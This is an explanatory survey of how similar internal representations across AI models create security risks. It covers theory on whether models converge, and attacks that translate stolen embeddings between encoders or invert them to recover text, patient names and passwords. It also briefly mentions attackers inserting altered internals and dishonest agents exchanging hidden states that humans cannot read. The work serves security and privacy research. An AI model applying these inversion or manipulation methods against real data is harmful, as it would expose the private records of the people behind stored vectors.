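# Security risks of similar and translatable representations across AI models

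## What models store and share, and how similarity could expose it

Neural networks compute only with numbers, so a language or image model must first convert its input into numbers. These are arranged in ordered lists called vectors, and the vector that encodes an input at some point in the model's computation is the model's representation of that input. Two models that different companies trained on different data produce different vectors for the same sentence. But the vectors may be related to one another in similar ways, so that sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. If the similarity goes far enough, a thief who takes vectors from one model might be able to use another model to read them, and an attacker who learns to manipulate one model's internals might be able to manipulate a second model the same way. Companies and hobbyists now store,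 exchange and publish model internals in large quantities, so this similarity matters for security as well as for theory.

### How text becomes vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in sequence. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer can use the vectors of other tokens to update a token's vector, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. For a 1,000-token prompt, a 32-layer model computes 32,000 hidden states, each typically thousands of numbers long.

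Attention, the step in which tokens draw on one another, uses two more vectors per token at every layer. The model matches later tokens against the key, and the value holds the content those tokens take up. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of AI agents that exchange internal data, separates two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and computes all the prompt's keys and values. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, using the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The software stores these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. A model that loads the cache can continue without rereading the text.

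An embedding is coarser because it represents a whole text or image with one vector. The model that produces it, called an encoder, commonly averages the hidden states of its last layer or picks one of them. (Liu also uses "embedding" for the single-token vectors in the lookup table, which are different.) OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a page of developer documentation, gives default lengths of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers for the company's two third-generation encoders. The length is the same for a single word as for a text at the limit of 8,192 tokens.

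The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The value runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones. For example, an encoder that produces two numbers per text might give one text the vector (3, 4) and a close paraphrase (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. An unrelated text at (4, −3) has similarity 0 with the first.

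A second encoder might produce the same picture after a quarter turn, with the first text at (−4, 3), its paraphrase at (−3, 4) and the unrelated text at (3, 4). Every similarity within this encoder is the same as before, 0.96 between the text and its paraphrase and 0 between the text and the unrelated one. But the first text's vectors in the two encoders have a similarity of 0, and anyone who compared the lists directly would match the first text in one encoder with the unrelated text in the other, since both sit at (3, 4). The encoders agree completely about which texts are alike, but their vectors need a map (here, a quarter turn back) before they can be compared.

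Real encoders show the first half of this pattern. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared raw embeddings of the same texts from five text encoders. Average similarity was effectively zero (−0.03 to 0.04) for pairs built on different underlying networks, and 0.38 to 0.68 for pairs that shared one. Raw similarity can't show whether a simple map would bring the dissimilar pairs together.

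### Probes, steering vectors and adapters

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as a text's language or tone, from hidden states. Similar methods work on embeddings, which can reveal properties that no one designed them to record. In an OpenAI demonstration, a standard statistical model trained on the embeddings of food reviews predicted the reviewers' star ratings with an average error of 0.39 stars.

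A steering vector changes a model's hidden states instead of reading them. The developer picks a direction v and adds it to a hidden state h while the model runs, so that later layers receive h + αv, where α sets the strength. The right direction can, for example, make the output more formal or make the model refuse more often. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change.

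Adapters do change the weights, though cheaply. Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying a vector x by a large weight matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes

h = Wx + BAx

and the effective weight matrix becomes W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns and B has d rows and r columns, where r, the rank, is small. A squeezes the input down to r numbers and B spreads them out again to d, which means that the correction can act along at most r directions. It costs r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, that is about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only some of the attention matrices adapted,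 Hu and colleagues cut the file for each specialised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Steering and adapting both add something to a layer's output. A steering vector adds the same quantity every time, while an adapter adds a quantity, BAx, that depends on the input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats the two kinds of change together. But BA is a correction to one particular W and does nothing on its own. Even when two adapters share a base model, a KV cache computed under one is generally invalid under the other, as Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*. "Invalid" here means that the cache can't be reused exactly, which leaves open how far apart the two sets of cached vectors are.

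### Where these objects turn up

Most embeddings are stored in vector databases. A company embeds its documents once, stores the vectors, embeds each incoming question with the same encoder and retrieves the documents with the highest cosine similarity. The security firm UpGuard (2025) surveyed internet-accessible installations of Chroma, an open-source vector database, and found that 406 of 1,170 returned data to anonymous visitors. Most of these held little beyond experiments, but a few contained customer support logs and other real material. Chroma also stores the documents as readable text, so visitors could read them without decoding any vectors.

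The harder case is a vector that remains after its text is deleted, or is shared without it. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that many databases only mark a record as deleted and leave its vector in the index file on disk. Customers may also share vectors deliberately. OpenAI says they may share embeddings online because they own them, but this doesn't address confidentiality.

KV caches sit inside hosted inference, the service by which a provider runs a model for paying customers. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, and providers save the cached keys and values to avoid repeating the work. Retention varies a good deal:

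- OpenAI stores the keys and values and not the tokens themselves, possibly in encrypted form on storage local to the processors. Customers of its recent models can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, and some older models keep entries for up to 24 hours.
- Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives lifetimes of five minutes or one hour, with the cache held in memory and promptly deleted after expiry.
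- Microsoft's *Prompt caching* describes moving caches to local storage for up to 24 hours when memory fills. Microsoft does not share in-memory caches between customer subscriptions.

Storing vectors instead of tokens gives less protection than one might hope. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) concludes from its decoding tests that a stored or translated cache should be protected as carefully as the prompt.

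Internals also move between machines and between models. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points to serving systems that run prefill and decode on different processors and send the cache from one to the other. In a newer practice, AI agents pass each other hidden states or caches instead of written messages. Liu found eighteen representative methods by July 2026. The practice is attractive because it offers more bandwidth. Liu estimates that one token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. The larger figure measures storage, and only testing can show how much of it an eavesdropper could use. The channel is also harder to inspect than text because humans cannot read it.

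Adapters are the most public of these objects. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of them, each trained on top of a particular base model (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*). *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists widely used serving programs that load them. In a census of 7,051 public adapters, Kliukovkin found that the median rank was 16 and that 1% of the adapters drew 30% of the downloads. A public adapter may have been trained on far less public data, such as the clinical notes, customer conversations and proprietary code that Tan, Du and Feng (2026) mention in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*

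Labels in these collections are unreliable. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that only 6 of 80 adapters, drawn at random from searches for two families of base model, passed a check for whether they were usable on the model they were supposed to fit. Most of the failures were adapters for a different base model, and many of those presumably work well on that model.

### What an attacker may hold

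How much an attacker can learn depends on what they start with. Most published work assumes one of four levels of access. In each, the attacker already holds some vectors and wants to know what they encode.

| Level of access | What the attacker has besides the vectors | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors alone | Nothing from the encoder that made them | Comparing the vectors with each other, and their overall arrangement with that of a known encoder |
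| Vectors with some matching texts | The original texts for a portion of the vectors | Running those texts through another encoder to get paired data, and fitting a map to the pairs |
| Query access to the encoder | The ability to submit texts and receive vectors | Producing as many new pairs as the budget permits |
| Full access to the weights | The model itself | Computing every internal vector directly, with no need for a second model |

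"Paired data" means vectors from two models for the same inputs. Unpaired data comes from unmatched inputs, and it is all that an attacker who has only vectors can assemble. Jha and colleagues study the unpaired case. Their hypothetical attacker has a dump of a compromised database of vectors from an unknown encoder and cannot query that encoder. The attacker does have a different encoder and knows, for instance, that the hidden documents are English text.

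This is the hardest setting for the attacker, and an actual thief may well have an easier task. Many encoders are public or for sale, so a thief who has only vectors can sometimes gain query access just by learning the encoder's name. Queries are also cheap. OpenAI lists its smaller encoder at roughly 62,500 pages of text per dollar.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for worrying about similar representations rests on four premises:

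1. Separately trained models share geometry. They arrange the same inputs in similar shapes, as the conjecture known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would lead one to expect.
2. An attacker can find a map from one model's space to the other's with the data and access that the attacker actually has.
3. What the map carries across remains usable. A translated vector still gives up the text or the topic, or a translated steering vector still steers.
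4. The attacker can obtain the internals in question, or insert altered ones into a running system.

The argument needs all four, and each can fail while the others hold. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between encoders on unpaired data. They provide examples for the first three, although they interpret their results mainly as evidence that the geometry is universal.

The clearest case is the search for a map between two encoders. With 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, the translator ranked the right counterpart first among 8,192 candidates for 81% of texts. With 10,000 vectors, it did so for only 1%. Each encoder's geometry was the same in both runs, and only the number of vectors available to the attacker changed.

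A high average similarity between translated vectors and the correct ones is weak evidence of a leak, because the vectors can all sit in roughly the right region and still be impossible to tell apart. For one pair of encoders, GTR and E5, the average cosine similarity was 0.83 on the kind of text the translator had trained on and 0.82 on medical records. But the share of translated vectors whose nearest match was the correct one fell from 84% to 1% on the medical records, and the translated records revealed diseases no more often than untranslated ones did.

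A failed translation attack cannot by itself show whether two models' representations differ in shape or the method missed a map between them. Translation into CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, worked poorly from several text encoders, and from one of them, GTE, it was only somewhat better than chance. But translation in the other direction, from CLIP into a text encoder called Granite, ranked the right vector first 72% of the time, so a map into CLIP may exist that the method didn't find.

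An ordinary customer of a hosted chat model sends and receives only text, and has no access to the model's hidden states or KV cache, even if the model closely resembles one the customer can download. Liu observes that methods for passing hidden states between agents require white-box access to both models, meaning the ability to see and alter their internals. An intruder or a dishonest agent in such a system would have this access.

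Some attacks don't require the fourth premise. In an input-space attack, an attacker can craft a text using a surrogate model that is open to inspection, then submit it to the target as an ordinary prompt. This requires no access to the target's internals, unlike a representation-space attack, which changes the vectors inside the target.

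## What it means for two models to converge

The first premise of the argument, that separately trained models share geometry, is ambiguous. Suppose that two models encode the same collection of texts. Someone who describes their representations as similar could mean any of four things:

- The models share neighbours. The texts closest to a given text in one model are also the closest to it in the other.
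- They share distances. Any two texts are as far apart in one model as in the other, apart from a change of scale for the whole space.
- They share a shape. A single rotation, with reflection allowed, carries every vector in one model onto its counterpart in the other.
- They share a function. Given the same input, they produce the same output.

If all the distances match exactly, some rotation and shift will lay one set of points on top of the other, so shared distances and a shared shape are equivalent. Real matches are approximate, and the two properties are then no longer equivalent. Two models may place closely related texts at matching distances but arrange the larger groups of texts differently, so that no single rotation fits the whole collection. Shared distances imply shared neighbours, but two models can share neighbours and still differ in their distances. A shared function neither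 implies any of the other three properties nor follows from them.

"Convergence" means that representations grow more alike as models improve. Two models can be very similar without any such trend, and similarity can rise from a very low level.

### Measuring neighbours and layout

The usual measure of shared neighbours is mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of n texts, one lists its k nearest texts in model X and its k nearest in model Y, and counts how many appear on both lists:

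overlap = average over all texts i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every text has the same k neighbours in both models. A small example has five texts, k = 2, and three models that each represent a text as a single number. The distance between two texts is the difference between their numbers.

| Text | Position in X | Nearest two in X | Position in Y | Nearest two in Y | Overlap of X and Y | Position in Z |
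|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C | 3 | C, D | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | A, C | 0 | A, C | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | A, B | 4 | A, D | 0.5 | 3 |
| D | 7 | B, C | 5 | A, C | 0.5 | 7 |
| E | 14 | C, D | 14 | C, D | 1 | 100 |

The overlap between X and Y is the average of the five scores, 0.7. This is only 0.2 above the chance level, which is the average score for unrelated models. The chance level is k/(n − 1), which here is 2/4 = 0.5. With 1,024 items and k = 10, it falls to about 0.01.

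Model Z differs from X only in the position of E, and every text keeps the same two neighbours, so the overlap between X and Z is 1, the maximum. But D and E are 7 apart in X and 93 apart in Z, while A and B are 1 apart in both, so no change of scale can make the distances match.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole layout. One first subtracts the average vector from all vectors in each model. Then one fills a table K with the dot products between every pair of texts in one model and a table L with those in the other. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, read as long lists:

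CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√Σ K_ij² · √Σ L_ij²)

CKA runs from 0 to 1 and does not change when either space is rotated or uniformly rescaled. When each text's position is a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.89 for X and Y and 0.83 for X and Z. Y is therefore closer to X than Z is under CKA, although Z is closer under neighbour overlap.

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) constructed starker cases from 20 points in five groups and scored how closely two models agree on the order of the distances between points. When they moved the groups but kept the arrangement inside each one, agreement was a perfect 1.00 among close neighbours and 0.14 over all pairs. When they kept the groups in place and shuffled the points inside them, agreement was −0.16 among the closest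 neighbours and 0.93 over all pairs.

Stretching one model's representation space along a single axis lowers CKA, although a simple linear map can undo the stretch. This matters for security because it means a low CKA score doesn't show that translation between two models is hard.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The idea that networks learn similar representations is older, but the current debate starts from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging toward "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and captions correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models recover the same world from both.

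The first experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs by measuring how many of each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours two models shared. Models that solved more of 19 benchmark tasks had more similar representations. Most of the 78 were small networks, many of them trained on synthetic images, so differences in training data may partly explain the contrast between strong and weak models.

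The better-known experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Huh and colleagues measured how many neighbours each image in a vision model shared with its caption in a language model. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with most of the difference unexplained.

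They suggested three causes:

- Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options.
- If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to be able to express it.
- Networks tend toward simple solutions, and larger ones more strongly, which rules out elaborate representations that fit the data equally well.

Huh and colleagues also derived convergence mathematically for an idealised learner that learns to distinguish observations that occur together from observations paired at random. The dot product of its vectors for two observations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If images and text both record every event in the world without loss, these statistics are the same for both, and so are the dot products. Real images and captions lose information.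 Huh and colleagues concede that no caption conveys the experience of a total solar eclipse and that a photograph can hardly express a belief in free speech. They found that more detailed captions raised the alignment, as this account would predict.

Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument covers every dot product, and so every distance, but their experiments compare only lists of neighbours, which is a much weaker kind of agreement. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They defended the switch on the ground that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Those similarities do matter to anyone looking for one rotation that fits a whole database. Huh and colleagues also suggested that convergence could help people find maps between spaces without paired data, and Jha and colleagues later trained their translator without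 such data.

A philosophical objection concerns the word "reality". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariation can't determine what a representation is about. An internal state that responds to dogs and to foxes at dusk might stand for "dog", or for "dog or fox at dusk". This matters less for security, since a thief needs vectors that vary reliably with the text and doesn't need to know what they refer to.

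### Correcting for chance

Raw similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models are no more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces this to two causes, one of which is width, the length of the vectors. When vectors have far more entries than there are inputs to compare, random vectors are all nearly at right angles to each other, so any two sets of them produce nearly the same table of dot products. The paper proves for a simple case that, with the number of inputs fixed, measured CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get longer, whatever the true similarity. In the image and caption test, the vectors had up to eight times as many entries as there were inputs.

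The other cause is depth. Two 30-layer models have 900 pairs of layers, and the highest of 900 scores will be higher than the highest of 100 even if every score is noise.

Their remedy, calibration, measures chance directly. They shuffled the captions so that each image had a random partner, then recomputed the score, including the search for the best pair of layers. A few hundred shuffles show what scores arise by luck, and the level that only 5% of them exceed becomes the threshold τ. The calibrated score is

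(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. For each measure they calculated how closely the score tracked the language model's capability, as a correlation:

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
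|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap (k = 10) | Which items are neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKA | The whole layout | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA corrected for chance by a formula | The whole layout | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (fewer pairs) | The fit after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The growth in similarity persisted for neighbours but largely disappeared for the global measures, although all 204 pairs were more alike than chance on both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close items, which tests whether models share the distances among near neighbours. Most pairs showed no similarity beyond chance on this test. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how near, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

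Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose an explanation in which each input has a short list of attributes that is the same for every model, and a model's vector is a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. Inputs that share many attributes end up close together in any good model. The directions, weights and noise vary by model, so the larger geometry can differ. The explanation also predicts less noise for things that appear often in training, and in their tests language models and text encoders did agree more closely on common English words than on rare ones. If that pattern extends to names and specialist terms, the details a thief most wants may be among the least well aligned.

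### The October reply

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself can remove a trend. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at every layer, but the chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer effectively uses, which varies a lot between layers. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the threshold is near the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if a different pair produced the best score. A larger model is then penalised more if one of its layers uses unusually many directions.

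Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, comparing each model with 17 vision models and calculating the rank correlation between the language model's size and its CKA score. Calibrating the maximum CKA across layers changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. For Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the chance level, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, calibration did not change the sign of the correlation in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

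Shi and colleagues tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which they had not predicted. The trend in neighbour overlap is also fragile. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before comparing vectors, and when Shi and colleagues skipped this step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed for both CKA (0.70 to −1.00) and neighbour overlap (0.84 to −0.92). Neither a rising raw CKA nor a flat calibrated CKA is good evidence about whether models converge.

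### How fine the agreement is

In a test with only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may also not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the number of neighbours at 10 and enlarged the collection. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models match a picture of a car with whatever other vehicles there are. In a large one, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues also found that alignment rises as language models get stronger, but that this rise levels off for recent models.

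Shi and colleagues point out that part of the fall comes from the change of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million are a far more select group than ten out of 1,024. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays roughly stable. So the two kinds of model share broad categories but much less of the detail within them.

Overlap is more stable between models that handle the same kind of data than between image models and text models. Koepke and colleagues found that it stayed stable for same-data pairs as the collection grew, and Shi and colleagues saw almost no decline between copies of one small language model trained from different random starting points. Most of the 2026 dispute is about images and text, so the results probably understate how much two text encoders share.

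*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models converge on local but not global structure, or on relations but not distances. Its global counterpart to neighbour lists is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length. After calibration, the overlap between trees also grew with model capacity. Alignment weakened at both scales when the lengths of the shared links had to match as well. The result for distances agrees with that of Gröger and colleagues. The evidence for global convergence is less secure, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, which is a local relation.

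### Language models compared with each other

Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models using hidden states from the second-to-last layer, averaged over each text. On ordinary web text, the rank correlation between two models' distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts, but about 0.10 when they included only each text's nearest 0.5% of the collection. Correlations usually shrink over a narrow range of values, which may explain some of the gap.

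This can be true even though Gröger and colleagues found the stronger case for convergence in local neighbourhoods, because Wu and Khosla measured the level of agreement and Gröger and colleagues measured its growth with capability. As models become more capable, their agreement on the broad layout can stay at the same high level while their agreement on neighbours rises from a low one.

Models can have highly similar representations without any training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared their hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions with random weights. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design and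 that training makes models less similar.

These CKA scores are uncalibrated, and with only 800 problems the width effect could inflate them. That effect can't explain the neighbour overlap, which was also higher for untrained models than for trained ones (0.592 against 0.435, with k = 5), because chance would give less than 0.01. Untrained transformers must pass along some features of the input in similar ways, perhaps its length or wording. Trained models could still become more similar as they improve, but a raw score of 0.6 or 0.8 is no evidence that two models have learned the same things.

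### Similar vectors, different behaviour

Usama and Chang also tested whether similar representations go with similar answers. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Pairs of models even had slightly higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on problems where their answers matched (0.906).

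Two models can also produce identical outputs even though the distances between their hidden states differ. Suppose a model's last step multiplies a hidden state h by a weight matrix W. Doubling the first entry of every hidden state and halving the weights that act on it changes the distances between hidden states but leaves the outputs exactly the same. More generally, replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ preserves the outputs for any invertible matrix V, because (WV⁻¹)(Vh) = Wh.

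Shi and colleagues show that training alone can produce such differences. They trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct their input. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size came within the preset tolerance for neighbours, distances or CKA. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the pairs agree reliably once the training sample was large enough. Larger networks trained on images only partly followed the theory, and their neighbours often matched even without the penalty.

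### What each kind of similarity would give an attacker

The risk from a stolen database depends on how similar two particular models are today. Whether models become more similar from one generation to the next affects only how that risk will change.

Shared neighbours would help the thief guess what the stolen vectors are about. If a group of them relate to one another the way medical notes do in a model the thief controls, they are probably medical notes. The thief would still have no coordinates for them in that model, so a tool built to decode that model's vectors could not read them. And if the two models' neighbours match only coarsely, the thief may recognise a medical note without learning which patient it describes.

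If two models share the same distances between vectors, a thief who knows the texts behind some of the vectors could work out where the rest belong, much as distances to several landmarks fix a position on a map. Errors in the distances make the result less precise. This kind of agreement has the weakest support in the comparisons of images with text. Wu and Khosla's figures suggest that language models also agree only loosely on the distances between close neighbours, which a thief would need to tell similar texts apart.

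A shared shape would help a thief most, because one rotation would translate the entire database, including texts the thief knows nothing about. If the match were exact, the thief could work out the rotation from about as many known texts as each vector has entries, or roughly 1,536 for OpenAI's smaller encoder. A thief with no known texts would have to find the rotation from the shape alone, and symmetry can make that impossible. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its outline doesn't show which corner is which.

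If two models compute the same function, one is a good surrogate for developing input-space attacks on the other. But models that give the same answers to ordinary inputs may still respond differently to one that an attacker has crafted, and how well measured similarity predicts the transfer of such attacks is an empirical question. For steering vectors, a more relevant comparison may be Jacobian-space alignment, which concerns how outputs respond to small changes in hidden states. A shared function would not help anyone read stolen vectors, since models with identical outputs can have quite different hidden states.

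## How much of a text can be recovered from its embedding

An attacker who can run the encoder that produced the stolen embeddings does not need to translate them. How much text the attacker can recover this way also indicates how much a perfect translation between encoders could reveal, because if an embedding cannot be decoded with access to its own encoder, translating it into another model's space is unlikely to help.

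Reconstructing an input from its representation is known as inversion. Encoders do not run backwards, so an attacker has to search for a text x whose embedding φ(x) is as close as possible to the stolen embedding e:

find the x that maximises cos(φ(x), e)

If the similarity reaches exactly 1, x is almost certainly the original. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^144 possible texts of 32 tokens, so nobody can try them all. The published methods differ mainly in how they narrow the search.

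### What counts as recovery

An attacker may want the exact text, an approximate text, or only an attribute such as the topic or the patient's sex. Success at one of these says little about the others, and the scores in common use can disagree sharply. Suppose the original is "the patient takes ten milligrams daily", and count each word as a token:

| Guess | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | What a reader would learn |
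|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient takes fifty milligrams daily | No | 83 | 83 | The treatment, with a wrong dose |
| daily ten milligrams the patient takes | No | 100 | 50 | Everything |
| someone is prescribed a small dose every day | No | 0 | 0 | That the text is about medication |

Token F1 combines the share of guessed words that appear in the original with the share of original words that appear in the guess. ROUGE-L combines the same two shares but counts only the words in the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words. All three scores range from 0 to 100, and none gives extra weight to more important words.

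Cosine similarity compares the embedding of the guess with the stolen embedding. An attacker can compute it without knowing the original text, so it can guide a search, but it can be high even when the guess gets important details wrong. Some researchers also use a language model to judge whether a reconstruction leaks anything about the original. This method can count a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, but it can also count a reconstruction that reveals very little.

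An attacker can infer attributes of a text without reconstructing it, as the earlier example of star ratings predicted from food reviews showed. Early attacks on embeddings mostly recovered only attributes or slightly more. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) lists work from 2020 that recovered keywords or unordered sets of words. A 2023 method called GEIA trained a language model to write out the whole sentence. Tragoudaras and Aslanidis reproduced its findings on several encoders in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025).

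### Vec2Text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov et al., 2023) compared both kinds of method on 32-token passages from Wikipedia. The word-set method reached a token F1 of 51 and GEIA reached 47, but neither recovered any passage exactly. Vec2Text, the paper's own method, recovered 92% of the passages exactly.

Vec2Text uses the encoder to check its guesses. One model, trained on millions of texts and their embeddings, turns the stolen vector into a first guess. The attacker embeds that guess with the same encoder. A second model, the corrector, then takes the guess, its vector, the stolen vector and the difference between the two vectors, and produces a better guess. The cycle repeats, and the strongest version keeps several candidate guesses at a time.

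In one example, the original was a sentence about a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birth date and town, and its similarity was 0.85. The second had the right year and profession and a similarity of 0.99, but the day and town were still wrong. The third differed from the original only by a comma, and the fourth matched it. A guess with a similarity of 0.99 can therefore still contain errors that matter in a personal record.

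Most of the gain came from re-embedding the guesses. After 50 rounds, a version that kept only one candidate guess recovered 52% of texts exactly, while one that never re-embedded its guesses recovered 4%. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered, since the corrector still recovered half the texts within 20 rounds when it started from random tokens.

The 92% figure applies to one open encoder, GTR, and to short passages like those in the training data. For ada-002, an older OpenAI encoder, exact recovery was 61% at about 32 tokens and 8% at about 81 tokens. Token F1 fell much less, from 96 to 84, so the method still recovered most of the words in the longer passages, but rarely all of them in the right order.

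Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on clinical notes, a kind of text that was not in its training data. They used a version of the notes with fake names inserted, cut each note to 32 tokens, and kept only those that contained a name. Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of notes exactly. It did best on generic words such as "arrived" and worst on detailed medical descriptions. For a hospital, the 89% is more worrying, since leaking a name and a rough account of the treatment would already be a serious breach.

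### What held up in the reproduction

Two years later, Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the experiments with the models that Morris and colleagues had released and reproduced the central results. Exact recovery was 94% for GTR at 32 tokens (originally 92%) and 8.1% for ada-002 at about 81 tokens (originally 8.0%).

Inversion worked much better when the texts were about as long as those the inversion model had been trained on. The model built for 32-token ada-002 inputs was not public, so Seputis and Langerak used the one built for up to 128 tokens. It recovered 4.8% of the 32-token texts, compared with 61% in the original paper. This is consistent with the original result, but it means an attacker who doesn't know the length of the hidden texts may need several inversion models.

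Results on unfamiliar collections were also weaker than in the original paper. Token F1 was 53 rather than 73 on Wikipedia passages of about 95 tokens, and 43 rather than 60 on biomedical abstracts of about 127 tokens. Seputis and Langerak suspect that the original team used further versions of the model. They also found that some of the original samples had as few as 90 texts, while theirs had 200. I would put more weight on the lower figures for long or unfamiliar text because their sample size was consistent.

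Seputis and Langerak also tested passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three strengths. Passwords are a hard test because a language model can't fill in a random string from context. The inversion model for ada-002 recovered exactly 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The inversion model for GTR recovered none, and it is unclear why. The easy passwords were often a name with a few digits and averaged 3.5 tokens, while the hard ones averaged 11.2, so the hard ones may have been more difficult to recover because they were longer, more random or both. Each password was also embedded on its own, so these results don't show that one could be recovered from the embedding of a long email, which would also encode the rest of the message.

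### Inversion without a model for each encoder

Vec2Text needs a separate inversion model for every encoder, each trained on about five million pairs of texts and embeddings. ZSinvert, introduced in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), avoids this per-encoder training. An ordinary language model generates possible continuations of a text, and the search keeps the ones whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector. Further rounds look for paraphrases of the best result. A correction model then combines the candidates into a better guess at the original text. The correction model needs training only once. Zhang and colleagues trained it on guesses for a single encoder, and it also improved the results for three others.

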